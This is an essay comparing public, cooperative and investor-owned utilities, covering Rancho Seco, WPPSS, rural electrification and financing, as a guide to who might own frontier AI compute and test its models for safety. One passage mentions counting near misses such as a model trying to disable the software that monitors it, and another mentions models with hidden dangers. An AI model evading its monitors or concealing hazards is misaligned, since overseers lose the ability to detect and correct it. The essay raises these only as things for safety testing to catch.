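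In 1986 residents founded Sacramentans for Safe Energy to get a public vote on closing the plant. They collected 50,000 signatures, but the board refused to call an election until a court ordered it to. That delayed the vote from November 1987 to June 1988. Meanwhile the general manager, Richard Byrne, advised the board to abandon the plant, warning that it might bankrupt the utility. The board rejected his advice and put its own measure on the ballot, proposing to run the plant for an 18-month trial and then hold a second vote.

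The board's measure won narrowly with 51.7 per cent, while the one for immediate closure got 49.6 per cent. The nuclear industry had put more than $1 million into the campaign, about four times what the plant's opponents had raised.

This election took place on 7 June 1988. *Nuclear Vote Held Binding*, a Los Angeles Times report from before the election, gives that date, which was a Tuesday, and *Voters Favoring Slow Growth, N-Plant* describes the early returns on Tuesday night. Sabey gives 6 June instead, and *The State* (1988), a Los Angeles Times news summary from that December, gives November.

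The plant then became safer, and in December 1988 the federal regulator left it off its new list of problem reactors. But it had needed more repairs that autumn, and a committee that included senior utility officials concluded that the district would be better off without it. The board had already brought the second vote forward to 6 June 1989, hoping to benefit from the plant's good performance over the summer.

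This time 53.4 per cent of voters rejected the plant, on a turnout of about 40 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sacramento Voters Shut Down Nuclear Plant*. The result was not legally binding, but most of the directors had promised to respect it, and the operators began shutting down the reactor the next day. But the board kept negotiating with a possible buyer until September. *Locals force nuclear power plant to close*, a press report from that month, reported 500 immediate layoffs and put the cost of decommissioning at about $240 million. The plant had supplied more than a third of the district's electricity.

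Sacramento's voters were the first in America to close a working reactor. Fifteen earlier referendums had failed to do so, according to *Ranch Seco* (1989). The campaigners won by talking about money, because they believed that safety arguments alone would never persuade a majority. Polls found that most residents supported nuclear power in principle, but their electricity rates had risen by 184 per cent in ten years. The plant's safety was improving when they voted to close it.

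Public ownership gave Rancho Seco's customers a say in whether to keep the reactor, which customers of an investor-owned utility would not have had. But they did not use it until three and a half years after the accident, whereas the federal regulator had closed the plant within days. They might have kept an equally dangerous reactor if it had been cheap and reliable, and a popular AI model with a hidden danger would be much more like that reactor than like Rancho Seco.

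### The Kingston ash spill and the Camp Fire

On 22 December 2008, a dike failed at the Kingston coal plant in Tennessee, which is run by the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). More than a billion gallons of wet coal ash buried about 300 acres and poured into a river. The TVA's inspector general found that the agency had failed to act on internal warnings from as early as the 1980s. The spill killed nobody, but many cleanup workers later became ill and sued the contractor that had employed them. The cleanup cost more than $1 billion, most of which the TVA recovered from its customers.

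On 8 November 2018, a worn metal hook broke on an almost century-old power line owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), an investor-owned company in California. The resulting Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The company had not inspected the line properly. It filed for bankruptcy, agreed to a $13.5 billion settlement with victims of this and other fires, and pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

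PG&E's shareholders had much more at stake than the TVA's managers did. California can make a utility pay for a fire started by its equipment even if the utility was not negligent, and PG&E's shares lost more than four fifths of their value within about ten weeks. Under the earlier model of a safety test, such owners should want the test because they bear a large share of the harm. The company was also on criminal probation at the time for a 2010 gas explosion that killed eight people. Despite its heavy liability and oversight by a state regulator, PG&E did not replace the hook.

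The TVA had no shareholders to lose money, and the federal government had no specific national standards for storing coal ash until 2015. Each disaster is a single case, so neither proves much about ownership in general. They do show that neither public ownership nor financial liability is enough by itself to make managers spend money on an old dike or power line that hasn't failed yet.

### Judging an AI developer's record

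Researchers can compare utilities under different owners because there are thousands of utilities and they break rules often. Comparing frontier developers would be harder because there are few of them and their disasters would be rare. Suppose each release by an investor-owned developer had a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and each release by a public developer had a 1 per cent chance. After 50 releases, or more than 12 years at one every three months, the investor-owned developer would still have a 36 per cent chance of having caused no disaster. Researchers would need more than 2,000 releases from each kind of developer to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards.

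Hausman avoided this problem by studying smaller incidents, and researchers could do the same for AI by counting near misses, such as a model that tries to disable the software monitoring it. But a model's bad behaviour may go unnoticed unless someone tests for it, whereas a reactor's emergency shutdown is hard to overlook. A developer that tested for three more months would probably find more problems and could end up with a worse record than a careless rival. A fair comparison would need the same outside testers to run the same tests on every developer's models.

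Utilities also have rules that define failure. The Safe Drinking Water Act limits contaminants, so a laboratory test can show that a city's water exceeds a limit. Konisky and Teodoro assume that the regulator knows whether each facility has complied. For a new kind of model, experts may disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how much testing is enough. An owner who wanted an early release, whether a fund manager or a cabinet secretary, could then choose the opinion that supported it.

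The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close Rancho Seco at once, and Hausman's explanation relies on the same power. No American agency licenses frontier models as the commission licenses reactors. If Congress created one, it would have more influence over an investor-owned developer than over a federal one, judging by the evidence on fines. A public developer would therefore need an unusually independent regulator, perhaps with its own budget and directors whom the president could not easily dismiss.

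The nuclear industry also polices itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has both public and investor-owned utilities as members. Companies set it up after Three Mile Island to inspect one another's reactors, because they realised that one operator's accident could turn the public against all of them. In April 1989 the Institute sent Sacramento's board a letter listing all the managers who had come and gone at Rancho Seco. AI developers could form a similar body without giving up any of their machines, and its inspectors would understand the models better than most government officials do. It would still need a regulator behind it, because the Institute could warn Sacramento's board but had no power to close the plant.

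## Operating costs and the financing of large plants

An owner with high running costs or expensive loans has less money to spend on three more months of testing. Utilities' records show how much ownership affects both. Public owners often run local power lines as cheaply as investors do, or more cheaply, but public and cooperative owners have had more trouble with large plants. Frontier compute consists of very large plants.

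### Running costs and prices

Supplying electricity mainly involves generating it in plants and distributing it along local lines to homes and businesses. Kwoka (2005), in *The comparative advantage of public ownership*, estimated how the cost of each activity varied with ownership across American utilities. Private utilities had lower costs in generation, while public ones generally had lower costs in distribution.

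Kwoka's explanation is that quality is harder to specify in distribution. A buyer can measure a megawatt-hour exactly, but can't easily write down how hard a repair crew should try to reach a remote farm. Hart and colleagues made the same distinction in their work on prisons. Their model predicts that public ownership does relatively best where quality is hard to specify, which fits Kwoka's results. But the model also predicts that private managers always have lower costs, which wasn't true in distribution.

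Customers care more about prices than costs. Kwoka's *Governance Alternatives and Pricing in the U.S. Electric Power Industry* (2002) found that public utilities charged significantly less than private ones, even after controlling for costs and subsidies, and that households benefited most. Kitchens and Jaworski, however, later found almost no difference in household prices in 1940. Kwoka thinks the most likely reason for the gap in the 2002 study is that private utilities are regulated. Prices were also lower where voters elected the regulators, commissions had fewer members and utilities' governing bodies met in public, all of which a state could arrange without public ownership.

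Business customers may gain less. The World Bank's *Private versus public electricity distribution utilities* compared 201 cities worldwide and found no significant difference between public and private distributors in how well they served businesses.

Jang (2018), in *Ownership Structure and Performances*, compared American cooperatives with investor-owned utilities from 2001 to 2014. The two groups were similarly profitable and used their plants about equally well. Cooperatives had lower fixed costs, but each extra megawatt-hour became more expensive as they produced more, while investor-owned utilities benefited from economies of scale. Only 185 of the 2,275 annual records came from cooperatives, and most of those cooperatives were far smaller than the investor-owned utilities, so the results are a rough guide to what a very large cooperative would cost.

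Los Angeles County allows a closer comparison, because it is served by both a municipal utility and an investor-owned one, Southern California Edison. *The Cost & Carbon of Competing Utility Models* (Grab, 2025) found that the two seemed to be converging on both cost and climate. Legal Planet's *Can Public Ownership Fix Our Electricity Woes?* (2025), which summarises research from the University of California, Los Angeles, considers whether a public buyout would lower the high bills that many Californians blame on the profit motive. It concludes that neither kind of ownership is a panacea, because each has its own legal, political and economic constraints.

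### Subsidies, territory and size

Some of these differences have little to do with how well anyone runs a utility. Investors pay no federal income tax on the interest from most municipal bonds, so they accept a lower rate. An investor taxed at 35 per cent earns as much from a tax-free bond at 3.9 per cent as from a taxable bond at 6 per cent. A city that borrows $1 billion at the lower rate saves $21 million a year in interest. The federal government loses the same amount in tax, so taxpayers elsewhere help pay for the city's electricity. Rural cooperatives got a similar advantage from low-interest federal loans.

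A city that built a data centre for a frontier developer would probably not get this subsidy. Federal law generally withdraws the exemption if private businesses use more than a tenth of a project and their payments cover more than a tenth of its debt. A developer that rented the whole building would exceed both limits.

Cooperatives look worse than they are because of the territory they serve. Meade and Söderberg (2017) point out in *Welfare-Maximising Investors?* that customers tend to form their own utility where investors see no profit. Their model depends on how much customers value good service, but the cost of power lines gives a simpler example. Suppose a village would use 100 − p units of electricity at a price of p dollars, and the lines are the only cost. An investor would earn the most by charging $50 and selling 50 units, which brings in $2,500, so it would build the lines only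 if they cost less than that.

If the villagers own the lines, they can use all 100 units and split the cost through a fixed fee. Those units are worth $5,000 to them, so they build at any cost below $5,000. Every village whose lines cost between $2,500 and $5,000 therefore ends up with a cooperative. This makes cooperatives more expensive on average, however well they are run.

Meade and Söderberg tried to correct for this in New Zealand, where several customer-owned distributors had passed to investors. After the correction, customer ownership was associated with greater efficiency and better quality. Their method uses the timing of local air-quality rules to predict which distributors changed hands. These rules mostly affected dense, wealthy places, where lines already cost less per customer, so the method may not fully separate the effects of ownership from those of density.

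A utility's size also matters. According to Meade and Söderberg, Kwoka found public owners cheaper and more reliable among smaller utilities, but the reliability figures did not adjust for differences in territory. In Boylan's research on storms, by contrast, municipal utilities spent more on their lines and still lost more power.

### Whether frontier compute resembles generation

A frontier data centre is more like a power plant than a local network. It is one huge site, and a tenant can measure what it supplies, such as the number of working chips and the hours they run. Running an AI service for the public is more like distributing electricity. Users can't easily specify how carefully the developer should look for dangerous behaviour, just as farmers can't specify how hard a repair crew should try.

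If Kwoka's results applied to AI, public owners would be at a disadvantage in running data centres but would do better at developing and serving models. Proposals for public compute that leave models in private hands would then assign each part to the wrong owner, since investors would run the data centres more cheaply and careless cost-cutting would be hardest to detect in developing and serving models.

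The comparison with local utilities is loose, because a utility's repair crews work among the people who elect its board, while an AI service may have users on every continent. A public owner can also pay a private company to run its machines, as the Department of Energy has done with its supercomputers. Running costs are a small part of the total for a frontier data centre. Most of the money goes on equipment, so financing terms matter more than the operator's skill.

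### Raising money without shareholders

Unlike investor-owned companies, cooperatives and cities can't sell new shares to build something large, so they use their customers' money and borrow the rest.

Cooperative members contribute mainly through capital credits, their share of past surpluses. This money costs the cooperative almost nothing because members expect no dividend, but it builds up slowly. The averages below come from Jang's data on utilities with large power plants.

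| | Cooperatives | Investor-owned utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $789 million | $5,636 million |
| Owners' equity, as a share of assets | 22% | 31% |
| Long-term debt, as a share of assets | 57% | 29% |
| Annual interest, as a share of long-term debt | 6.4% | 5.8% |

Cooperatives thus borrow about twice as much in proportion to their size, and pay more for it. Jang found that the cheap equity made up for the expensive debt at small cooperatives, but not at those with large plants. Heavy borrowing also makes a bad year riskier, because a business can skip a dividend but must still pay its lenders.

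Cities and public power districts usually sell revenue bonds, which they repay from the utility's income rather than from taxes. Cooperatives borrow from the federal government and from specialised lenders such as CoBank. Lenders want to know that customers will still be there in thirty years. A wholesale supplier can offer that assurance through requirements contracts, which bind local utilities to buy all or nearly all their power from it. If its costs rise, it can charge them more without losing their business.

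According to *Grassroots Democracies?*, NineStar Connect in Indiana has a contract to buy 95 per cent of its power from the Wabash Valley Power Alliance until 2060, even if other power is cheaper or cleaner. If a wind farm offered electricity for $20 less per megawatt-hour, and each of NineStar's 17,000 members used 12 megawatt-hours a year, switching entirely would save each member $240 a year, but the contract would allow only $12 of that. The limit would still apply if members elected a completely new board.

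To adapt, NineStar buys wind power through the Alliance, stores some of it in a battery and offers lower prices when power is cheap. Members who signed up for those prices saved an estimated 10 to 15 per cent on their monthly bills.

A requirements contract could make a compute cooperative better at enforcing safety rules. A developer that rents compute can escape a testing condition by switching providers, but not if it has promised to get 95 per cent of its compute from the cooperative. It would also be unable to leave if the cooperative raised its prices, bought the wrong chips or relaxed its rules. Few developers would sign a 34-year contract, because they can't predict which chips they will want in five years.

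### The Washington Public Power Supply System

The most ambitious attempt by small public utilities to build large plants together ended in what was then the biggest municipal bond default in American history. The fullest account comes from the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a planning body authorized by Congress in 1980.

Seventeen public utilities in Washington state formed the Supply System in 1957 to build plants that none of them could afford alone. In 1965 its managing director, Owen Hurd, announced that nuclear power was the region's future. At the time, the Supply System operated only a small hydroelectric plant and was building a generating station beside a government reactor. It later started building five reactors of its own.

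The federal Bonneville Power Administration backed the first three reactors through an arrangement called net billing. Suppose a local utility owed Bonneville $20,000 a month for power and the Supply System $15,000 for its share of a reactor. The utility would pay the Supply System $15,000, and Bonneville would accept the remaining $5,000 as full payment of its own bill. Bonneville recovered the difference by raising its rates for all its customers. It therefore had to fund construction that the Supply System controlled.

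New tax rules in 1972 ruled out net billing for later plants, so local utilities had to back reactors 4 and 5 themselves. 88 of them signed contracts in July 1976, each promising to pay its share of the costs whether or not the reactors ever produced electricity. The signers included 43 rural cooperatives, 21 cities and 23 public utility districts, according to the Supreme Court of Washington's *Chemical Bank v. WPPSS* (1983).

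They signed because they expected a shortage. Bonneville had warned them a few weeks earlier that it would not be able to meet their growing needs by the mid-1980s. But the forecasts behind this warning were partly circular. Many small utilities had no forecasters, so they relied on Bonneville's estimates and reported these to a regional committee, which added them up and sent the totals back to Bonneville. The committee expected demand to grow by nearly 5 per cent a year and assumed that higher prices would make little difference. Its forecasts were too high by as much as 1,600 megawatts a year, the output of about one and a half reactors.

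Seattle's city council rejected the reactors after heated public hearings, in the same month that the 88 utilities signed. An environmental group had earlier sued the city and agreed to drop the case if the city paid for an independent forecast of electricity demand. The forecasters concluded that people would use less electricity as it became more expensive, and that saving energy could meet most of the city's future needs. Many of the 88 utilities also had elected boards or councils, but Seattle's council had the advantage of a forecast from people who weren't trying to build power plants.

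| Reactor | Early estimate | Later estimate or final cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.0 billion | $4.3 billion | Construction stopped at 65% |
| 2 | $0.5 billion | $3.2 billion | Opened in 1984 |
| 3 | $1.4 billion | $4.6 billion | Construction stopped at 76% |
| 4 | $1.4 billion | $3.6 billion | Cancelled at 24% |
| 5 | $1.3 billion | $6.2 billion | Cancelled at 16% |

The cost figures come from the Council's history. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions in Washington* (1988) gives an even higher final estimate for reactors 4 and 5, almost $12 billion combined.

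The SEC's investigators found that the Supply System's "tight but attainable" budgets were in practice too low. By its own analysis, the budgets it adopted in 1980 had only a 20 per cent chance of being enough. That November, a quick review found that the five reactors would cost $4.4 billion more than planned. The managing director rejected the estimate and adopted an increase of $1.38 billion. The Supply System never told investors about the $4.4 billion estimate.

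The local utilities had little reason to ask questions, because their contracts postponed payment until the reactors opened or until 1988, unless the Supply System cancelled the reactors first. Meanwhile, the Supply System borrowed more money to pay interest on its existing debt. By 1981, 45 cents of every new dollar it borrowed for reactors 4 and 5 went to interest. The committee that represented the 88 utilities took little part in important decisions until 1980, when the Supply System asked the utilities to guarantee shorter loans that might come due sooner.

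In May 1981 the Supply System halted work on both reactors. Its bankers would lend more only if the local utilities began paying half the interest, and the utilities refused. The Supply System cancelled the reactors in January 1982. OPALCO, a small cooperative among the 88 utilities, expected to owe $45 million over thirty years and to raise its members' rates by 60 per cent, according to its *Washington Public Power Supply System Debacle*. OPALCO filed for bankruptcy protection.

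The state's Supreme Court then ruled in June 1983 that Washington's cities and utility districts had lacked the legal power to sign the contracts. State law let them buy electricity, but the court held that a duty to pay "for no electricity is hardly the purchase of electricity". The law also let them own power plants, but the contracts gave them no ownership. The ruling cancelled contracts covering more than 68 per cent of the Supply System's costs on the two reactors, and later decisions released the other utilities. That August the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. Bondholders eventually got back about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*.

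Customers still had to pay for the first three reactors, because courts upheld net billing. Bonneville's rates rose more than sixfold from 1979 to 1983. In 2019 Bonneville still owed $6.7 billion, including $2.3 billion for two reactors that never opened. Its final payment on the working reactor is due in 2044.

Ownership explains only part of the disaster. Utilities elsewhere in the country had cancelled 26 planned reactors by 1976, and private companies had shares in two of the Supply System's five reactors. But the Supply System's arrangements made the mistakes easier to miss. The utilities that would eventually pay were not yet being billed, and they got their forecasts from organisations that wanted to build. A compute cooperative could repeat both errors if it borrowed to postpone its members' payments and relied on a chipmaker's forecast of demand for AI.

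Given the ruling, lenders would want proof that state law allows cities to pay for a shared data centre that might never open. South Carolina had written that permission into law for shared power plants, and its courts upheld the contracts.

### GAD eG

Cooperatives have owned data centres successfully, but for more predictable work. In 1963 German cooperative banks founded GAD eG in Münster, the first cooperative computing centre in the north-west of the country. By 2010 it served about 450 banks, according to the geographer Heineberg. It had grown through many mergers and had opened another large data centre in 2009.

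In *Cooperative Data Centers*, Merk (2026) concludes from the case of GAD that cooperative data centres can form when members save money by sharing, spread their risks, benefit from legal or financial advantages and trust the cooperative culture around them. GAD's banks were well suited to this because they needed similar software for similar accounts, and a small bank could not easily have built its own secure data centre. They also belonged to a wider network of cooperatives that already worked together.

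The pressure to cut costs eventually ended GAD's independence. Germany had one other large computing company for cooperative banks, Fiducia IT AG, which served the south and east. The two began discussing a merger in 2006, abandoned the idea, and tried again in 2010. The competition authority approved a merger in May 2012, but the talks collapsed two months later. They resumed at the end of 2013, and GAD's members agreed to a merger that took effect in 2015. Cooperative banks remained the main customers, but the new company was a stock corporation, in which votes normally depend on shares.

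Merk sees this as a general danger for cooperatives, which can drift towards demutualisation as costs rise and the market consolidates. Merk thinks the model works only with stable finance, concrete benefits and governance that can cope with scale. The merger did not bring quick savings either. The new group's profit fell from €31.1 million in 2017 to €6.5 million in 2018, partly because of merger costs, and the group had still not finished combining the two computer systems.

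GAD lasted 52 years, so the Platform Cooperativism Consortium has good reason to cite it as evidence that cooperative data centres can survive. But it is weak evidence that they could operate at the frontier. The merged group served 878 banks and took in €1.6 billion in all of 2018, while Anthropic's rent to SpaceX is due to reach nearly twice that every month. The banks could also estimate next year's workload from their number of accounts, whereas Anthropic greatly underestimated its growth in early 2026.

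### What members would have to pay

Suppose a cooperative wants to build a one-gigawatt data centre, about the size of Amazon's New Carlisle site, for $40 billion. The chips and other computing equipment cost $28 billion and last five years. The building and power equipment cost $12 billion and last twenty years. Lenders provide $30 billion at 7 per cent interest, and members contribute the other $10 billion, a slightly larger share than at Jang's cooperatives. These are round numbers for illustration.

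In the first year, the data centre would have to earn about $8.8 billion to cover its costs:

> $5.6 billion for wear on the chips + $0.6 billion for wear on the building + $2.1 billion in interest + $0.5 billion for electricity = $8.8 billion

This leaves out staff, repairs and the cost of developing a model. The table divides the total among different kinds of members and assumes that each developer pays in proportion to its use.

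| Members | First contribution from each | Yearly payment from each |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 households, as at Roanoke | $833,000 | $733,000 |
| 10 million users | $1,000 | $880 |
| 100 million users | $100 | $88 |
| A large developer using 60% of the machines | $6 billion | $5.3 billion |
| A small developer using 2% | $200 million | $176 million |

An ordinary electric cooperative couldn't build a plant this large. Ten million users might be able to contribute $1,000 each, since a typical electric cooperative member had $1,824 in capital credits in 2008. But electric cooperatives collected that money over many years through power bills, and the AI cooperative would need it before it had anything to sell. The yearly payment comes to about $73 a month per member. Members would probably use only a small part of the plant's capacity for their own questions, so the cooperative could sell the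 rest to outsiders, but it would then depend on customers who had no vote.

Only developers that were already large could afford co-ownership. A small developer would need $200 million at the start, and with that much it could rent compute without sharing the risk.

A national government could raise the $40 billion most easily. In the United States, that is less than $120 per person. But a public owner that wanted to match the leading developers would need far more than one site. Anthropic's long-term commitments alone are roughly $900 billion, or more than $2,600 per American.

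The short life of the chips makes financing harder. The owners of a power plant can repay a loan over thirty years, but a lender will want its money back before the chips are obsolete. At 7 per cent interest, a $1 billion loan costs $81 million a year to repay over thirty years and $244 million a year over five. The members would also have to find another $28 billion for new chips every five years, if prices stayed the same.

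A data centre can fall behind the frontier long before its chips wear out. Colossus was the largest known private cluster in May 2025, but eighteen months later Colossus 2 was more than seven times its size. A cooperative that took eighteen months to recruit members, hold a vote and arrange a loan could open a data centre already too small for the best models. The cooperative could still serve older models or rent out its machines for smaller jobs.

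### Borrowing in 2026

A new cooperative would compete for loans with some of the largest borrowers in the world. The Bank of England estimated in November 2026 that the big cloud companies would sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, more than double the previous year's total. These bonds make up about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial* (2026). The Bank expects the companies' financing needs to grow again in 2027. In September it had put the global debt behind AI investment at $450 billion, twice as much as a year before, according to Oral's *İngiltere Merkez Bankası’ndan AI ve borç uyarısı* (2026).

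Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, reports that the Bank put the exposure of six large companies, including Oracle and SpaceX, at just over $4 trillion. This figure, which is not a forecast of losses, includes leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment as well as bonds and other debt.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one place is increasingly likely to spread. In one simple circular arrangement, Google owns part of Anthropic and also rents it computers. If Anthropic ran out of money, Google would lose both rental income and money on its shares.

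Members of a cooperative would be in a similar position. If they stopped using the service, the cooperative would lose its income and they would lose their contributions. But they would be risking their own money on something they understood, whereas buyers of a complicated bond may not know which data centre they have financed.

Public owners would face these conditions too. The Bank reports that government bond yields are near their highest in two decades in several advanced economies, and that AI investment may be pushing up interest rates worldwide. A government that borrowed to build data centres would add to that pressure and pay the higher rate on all its new debt.

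### Debt and the pressure to sell capacity

The owner of an expensive machine loses money whenever the machine sits idle, and chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them. Debt makes it more urgent to keep the machines in use, because an owner that misses its loan payments may lose them to its lenders, while one that has paid in full can survive a few bad months.

Suppose the cooperative's members bear half the harm from a disaster, as in the earlier model, so a three-month safety test would save them $500 million. The cooperative rents its machines to a developer that pays only for what it uses. If the cooperative requires the test, some machines will sit idle for three months while the developer waits to launch. The data centre has to earn $2.2 billion in those three months, so the members would still benefit as long as it lost no more than about 23 per cent of that income.

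The lenders would stop the members much sooner. Loan repayments, including interest, come to about $1.5 billion every three months. Lenders often require a borrower's income after running costs to be well above its loan payments, say 1.25 times as much. The cooperative would break that rule if it lost about a tenth of its income. A delay that left 15 per cent of the machines idle would therefore be worth it to the members, but could put the cooperative in default.

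A fixed rent would protect the cooperative if a launch were delayed, because the developer would have to pay for the machines whether it used them or not. But this would also put the developer under more pressure to launch quickly. Anthropic's long-term commitments already put it under this kind of pressure.

Public bodies have more ways to avoid the problem. The Department of Energy buys supercomputers mostly with money from Congress, so no lender can seize one for spending three months on safety tests. But a city that sold revenue bonds would be nearly as constrained as the cooperative, because it would have promised the data centre's income to its bondholders.

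A cooperative could also borrow less. If each of its ten million members contributed $2,000 instead of $1,000 before the data centre opened, it would owe $20 billion instead of $30 billion. It could then lose almost a third of its income for three months without breaking its lenders' rule, and its members could require any safety test they considered worth the cost.

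## Who gets access, and on what conditions

Once an owner can pay for its machines, it must decide who may use them. Electric cooperatives have their best record in widening access, because they brought power to farms that investor-owned companies had mostly passed over.

### Wiring the farms

In 1935, 10.9 per cent of American farms had electricity from a central power station, according to the Rural Electrification Administration's *Rural Lines—USA*. About half had it by the end of the Second World War. Lewis and Severnini's *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* puts the share at nearly 100 per cent by 1960.

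Before 1935, a power company might connect a farm if the farmer paid $2,000 to $3,000 per mile of line. When 89 per cent of farms had no service, a committee of private utilities told the new agency that there were "very few farms requiring electricity for major farm operations" that still lacked it. *Electrifying Rural America* (Sablik, 2020) also attributes the companies' slowness to a lack of competition. By the 1930s a few holding companies owned many of them, and they could delay serving rural territory because no competitors were seeking it.

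The federal government lent $227 million for rural lines in the agency's first five years, according to *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013). The loans ran for 25 years at 3 per cent interest or less, when similar borrowers usually paid about 6 per cent. Kitchens and Fishback estimate that the low rate was worth 18 to 26 per cent of the amount lent, or $52 to $75 per customer for a typical project that borrowed $230,000 to reach 800 customers. Congress cut the rate to 2 per cent in 1944, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council. Borrowers defaulted on less than 1 per cent of the loans.

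Private companies could also borrow this money, at least at first. Many didn't apply because the agency insisted on low prices for farmers, which the companies thought would make the lines unprofitable. Cooperatives accepted the same terms and received 90 per cent of the funds. This is unusually good evidence that ownership mattered, although from 1936 the law also required the agency to prefer non-profit borrowers.

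The agency's engineers also used stronger wire, which needed about 18 poles a mile instead of 30, and helped bring the cost of a mile of line below $825. The agency lent farmers money for wiring and appliances, so that new lines had paying customers from the start. If a power company wanted too much for wholesale electricity, the agency could finance a power plant for the cooperative instead.

The historian Richard Hirsh thinks the usual story is unfair to the power companies, which quadrupled the number of farms they served between 1923 and 1933. According to the bookseller Woodslane's summary of his book, *Powering American Farms*, private firms connected more farms than the federal programme did until 1950. But they had started from a very low number, and some of their later building was a response to the cooperatives. When farmers organised a cooperative, a company would sometimes quickly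 build a "spite line" to take the most profitable part of the cooperative's territory. The cooperatives therefore probably led companies to connect some farms that never joined a cooperative.

Cooperatives had loans to repay, so they also left people out. The agency generally looked for about three members per mile. At $825 a mile for a line, three members owed $275 each, while a farmer alone on a mile of road would have owed all $825. Kitchens and Fishback found that the loans went mainly to places near the existing grid. One farmer in Georgia spent $50 on moving his house because his cooperative had told him that a line to it would cost him $165.

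### Black members of Southern cooperatives

Distance left some people without electricity. Many cooperatives, particularly in the South, also excluded Black farmers and sharecroppers, according to the Initiative for Energy Justice (2025), an advocacy group. Prejudice affected planning even before the federal programme began. In 1934, surveyors in North Carolina used a "correction factor" that took account of race when they estimated how much electricity customers on a new line would buy. Nobody knows how much their survey affected where the lines went.

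Membership did not guarantee equal treatment either. *A Question of Power* (Leifermann and Wehner, 1996) describes the Delta Electric Power Association in Mississippi, which served an area where about 40 per cent of people were Black. Its all-white board of large landowners had a history of charging households more than twice the rate that big farms paid for irrigation. Oleta Fitzgerald, who investigated cooperatives for the Southern Regional Council, a civil rights organisation, heard from maids that their employers' large houses had much lower bills than their own shacks. At another Mississippi cooperative, Twin Counties, she found that staff would cut off sick people who couldn't pay, and poor white members had the same complaint.

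Supplying electricity for irrigation can cost less than supplying homes, since one meter serves a very large user, so a gap between the two rates doesn't prove discrimination. But *Southern Electric Cooperatives Still Segregated* (Pace, 1984) reported that a Mississippi legislative committee found the state's cooperatives had the lowest operating costs of any electricity supplier there and the highest rates. Mississippi did not regulate those rates.

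| Period | Cooperatives surveyed | Black share of the people served | Black share of board seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–83 | Twelve Southern states | 24% | 2% (61 of 3,035) |
| 1995 | 78 in areas with many Black residents | 26% | 9% |
| 2016 | 313 Southern boards | Over 22% | 3% (90 of about 3,000) |

The 2016 count comes from ILSR's *Being black still a barrier to rural cooperative board membership*, which uses the population of whole states. The 1995 survey covered only places where Black candidates had the best chance, so its higher figure doesn't mean things improved and then got worse.

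Apathy among Black members can't explain these numbers. In the 1995 survey, they made up 35 per cent of the people at annual meetings, well above their share of customers. In 1983, the Southern Regional Council helped members challenge the boards of 21 cooperatives. At Twin Counties, about 200 supporters of the challengers and almost 300 supporters of the board came to the meeting, but the board won the vote 1,909 to 189 because it held so many proxies. Delta's directors walked out of their meeting when the challengers arrived, and re-elected themselves two months later.

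The challengers won only at Dixie Electric, near Baton Rouge, where Black and white members campaigned together. Members' bills then fell, and the new board turned an empty office building into a small-business centre that had helped create 256 jobs by 1996. So a change of control could improve service a great deal, but members achieved one at only one of the 21 cooperatives.

### The duty to serve

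Utility law has two old protections against this kind of treatment. Under the duty to serve, a utility with a local monopoly must supply everyone in its territory who pays and meets reasonable conditions. Under cost-based rates, it charges each class of customer roughly what that class costs to supply. The Southern cases show that both protections need an enforcer. Of the twelve states in the Council's first survey, only Arkansas and Virginia let their utility commissions regulate cooperatives' rates.

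Ownership also affects what a utility must do before it cuts a customer off. In 1974 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not require an investor-owned utility in Pennsylvania to give a customer notice and a hearing, because the company was not part of the government. Four years later the Court held that the city utility in Memphis did have to tell customers how they could dispute a bill before it disconnected them. Courts have mostly treated cooperatives as private. A developer that rented from a city could therefore demand a fair procedure before losing its machines, but a company or cooperative would owe it one only if the contract or a statute required it.

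The duty to serve and cost-based rates don't determine who gets chips first in a shortage. Suppose a cooperative has 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each to run, and at that price its members want 30,000. If it gave every member a third of what they asked for, a developer that needs 6,000 linked chips for a month would get 2,000 and take at least three months, and a hospital would get a third of the chips it needs to answer doctors' questions today.

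The cooperative could instead raise the price until members wanted only 10,000 chips, say to $5. That would favour the richest members. It might also fail, because cooperatives normally return any surplus in proportion to purchases. Members would expect to get back $3 of every $5, so the real price would still be $2 and they would still ask for 30,000 chips. For the higher price to reduce demand, the cooperative would have to share the surplus in some other way, such as equally among members.

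Electric utilities have partly solved the problem of allocating scarce power by charging less to factories that agree to switch off in a shortage, and by exempting hospitals from rolling blackouts. Compute owners could similarly offer discounts to developers who agree to give way to urgent users. Developers might accept because they can save a training run and resume it later. Someone would still have to decide which users count as urgent.

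### How public programmes share out compute

Public computing programmes mostly decide who gets access, and on what conditions, by asking applicants to describe their projects. The table covers five of these programmes. The capacity and demand figures are the best available for each, and some date from 2024 or 2025.

| Programme | Capacity | Who can apply | How it chooses | Demand and supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
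| National AI Research Resource (US) | About 5,000 H100-equivalents at its launch in 2024 | Researchers and teachers, and some small firms | Short written requests | More than 400 research teams served by mid-2025 |
| CalCompute (California) | None yet | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol and about 1,000 Intel chips in Cambridge | Universities, companies and public bodies | Calls for proposals of different sizes | Planned to grow twentyfold by 2030 |
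| EuroHPC AI factories (EU and partners) | 19 centres, the largest with about 24,000 Nvidia chips | Companies, researchers and public bodies | Quick approval for small requests, competition for large ones | Too thinly spread for a frontier model |
| IndiaAI | More than 38,000 chips, most of them privately owned | Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies | Screening, and a competition for model builders | 506 proposals to build large models, 12 chosen |

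All of these are small by frontier standards. Europe's largest machine has less than 2 per cent as many chips as Colossus 2, measured in H100-equivalents.

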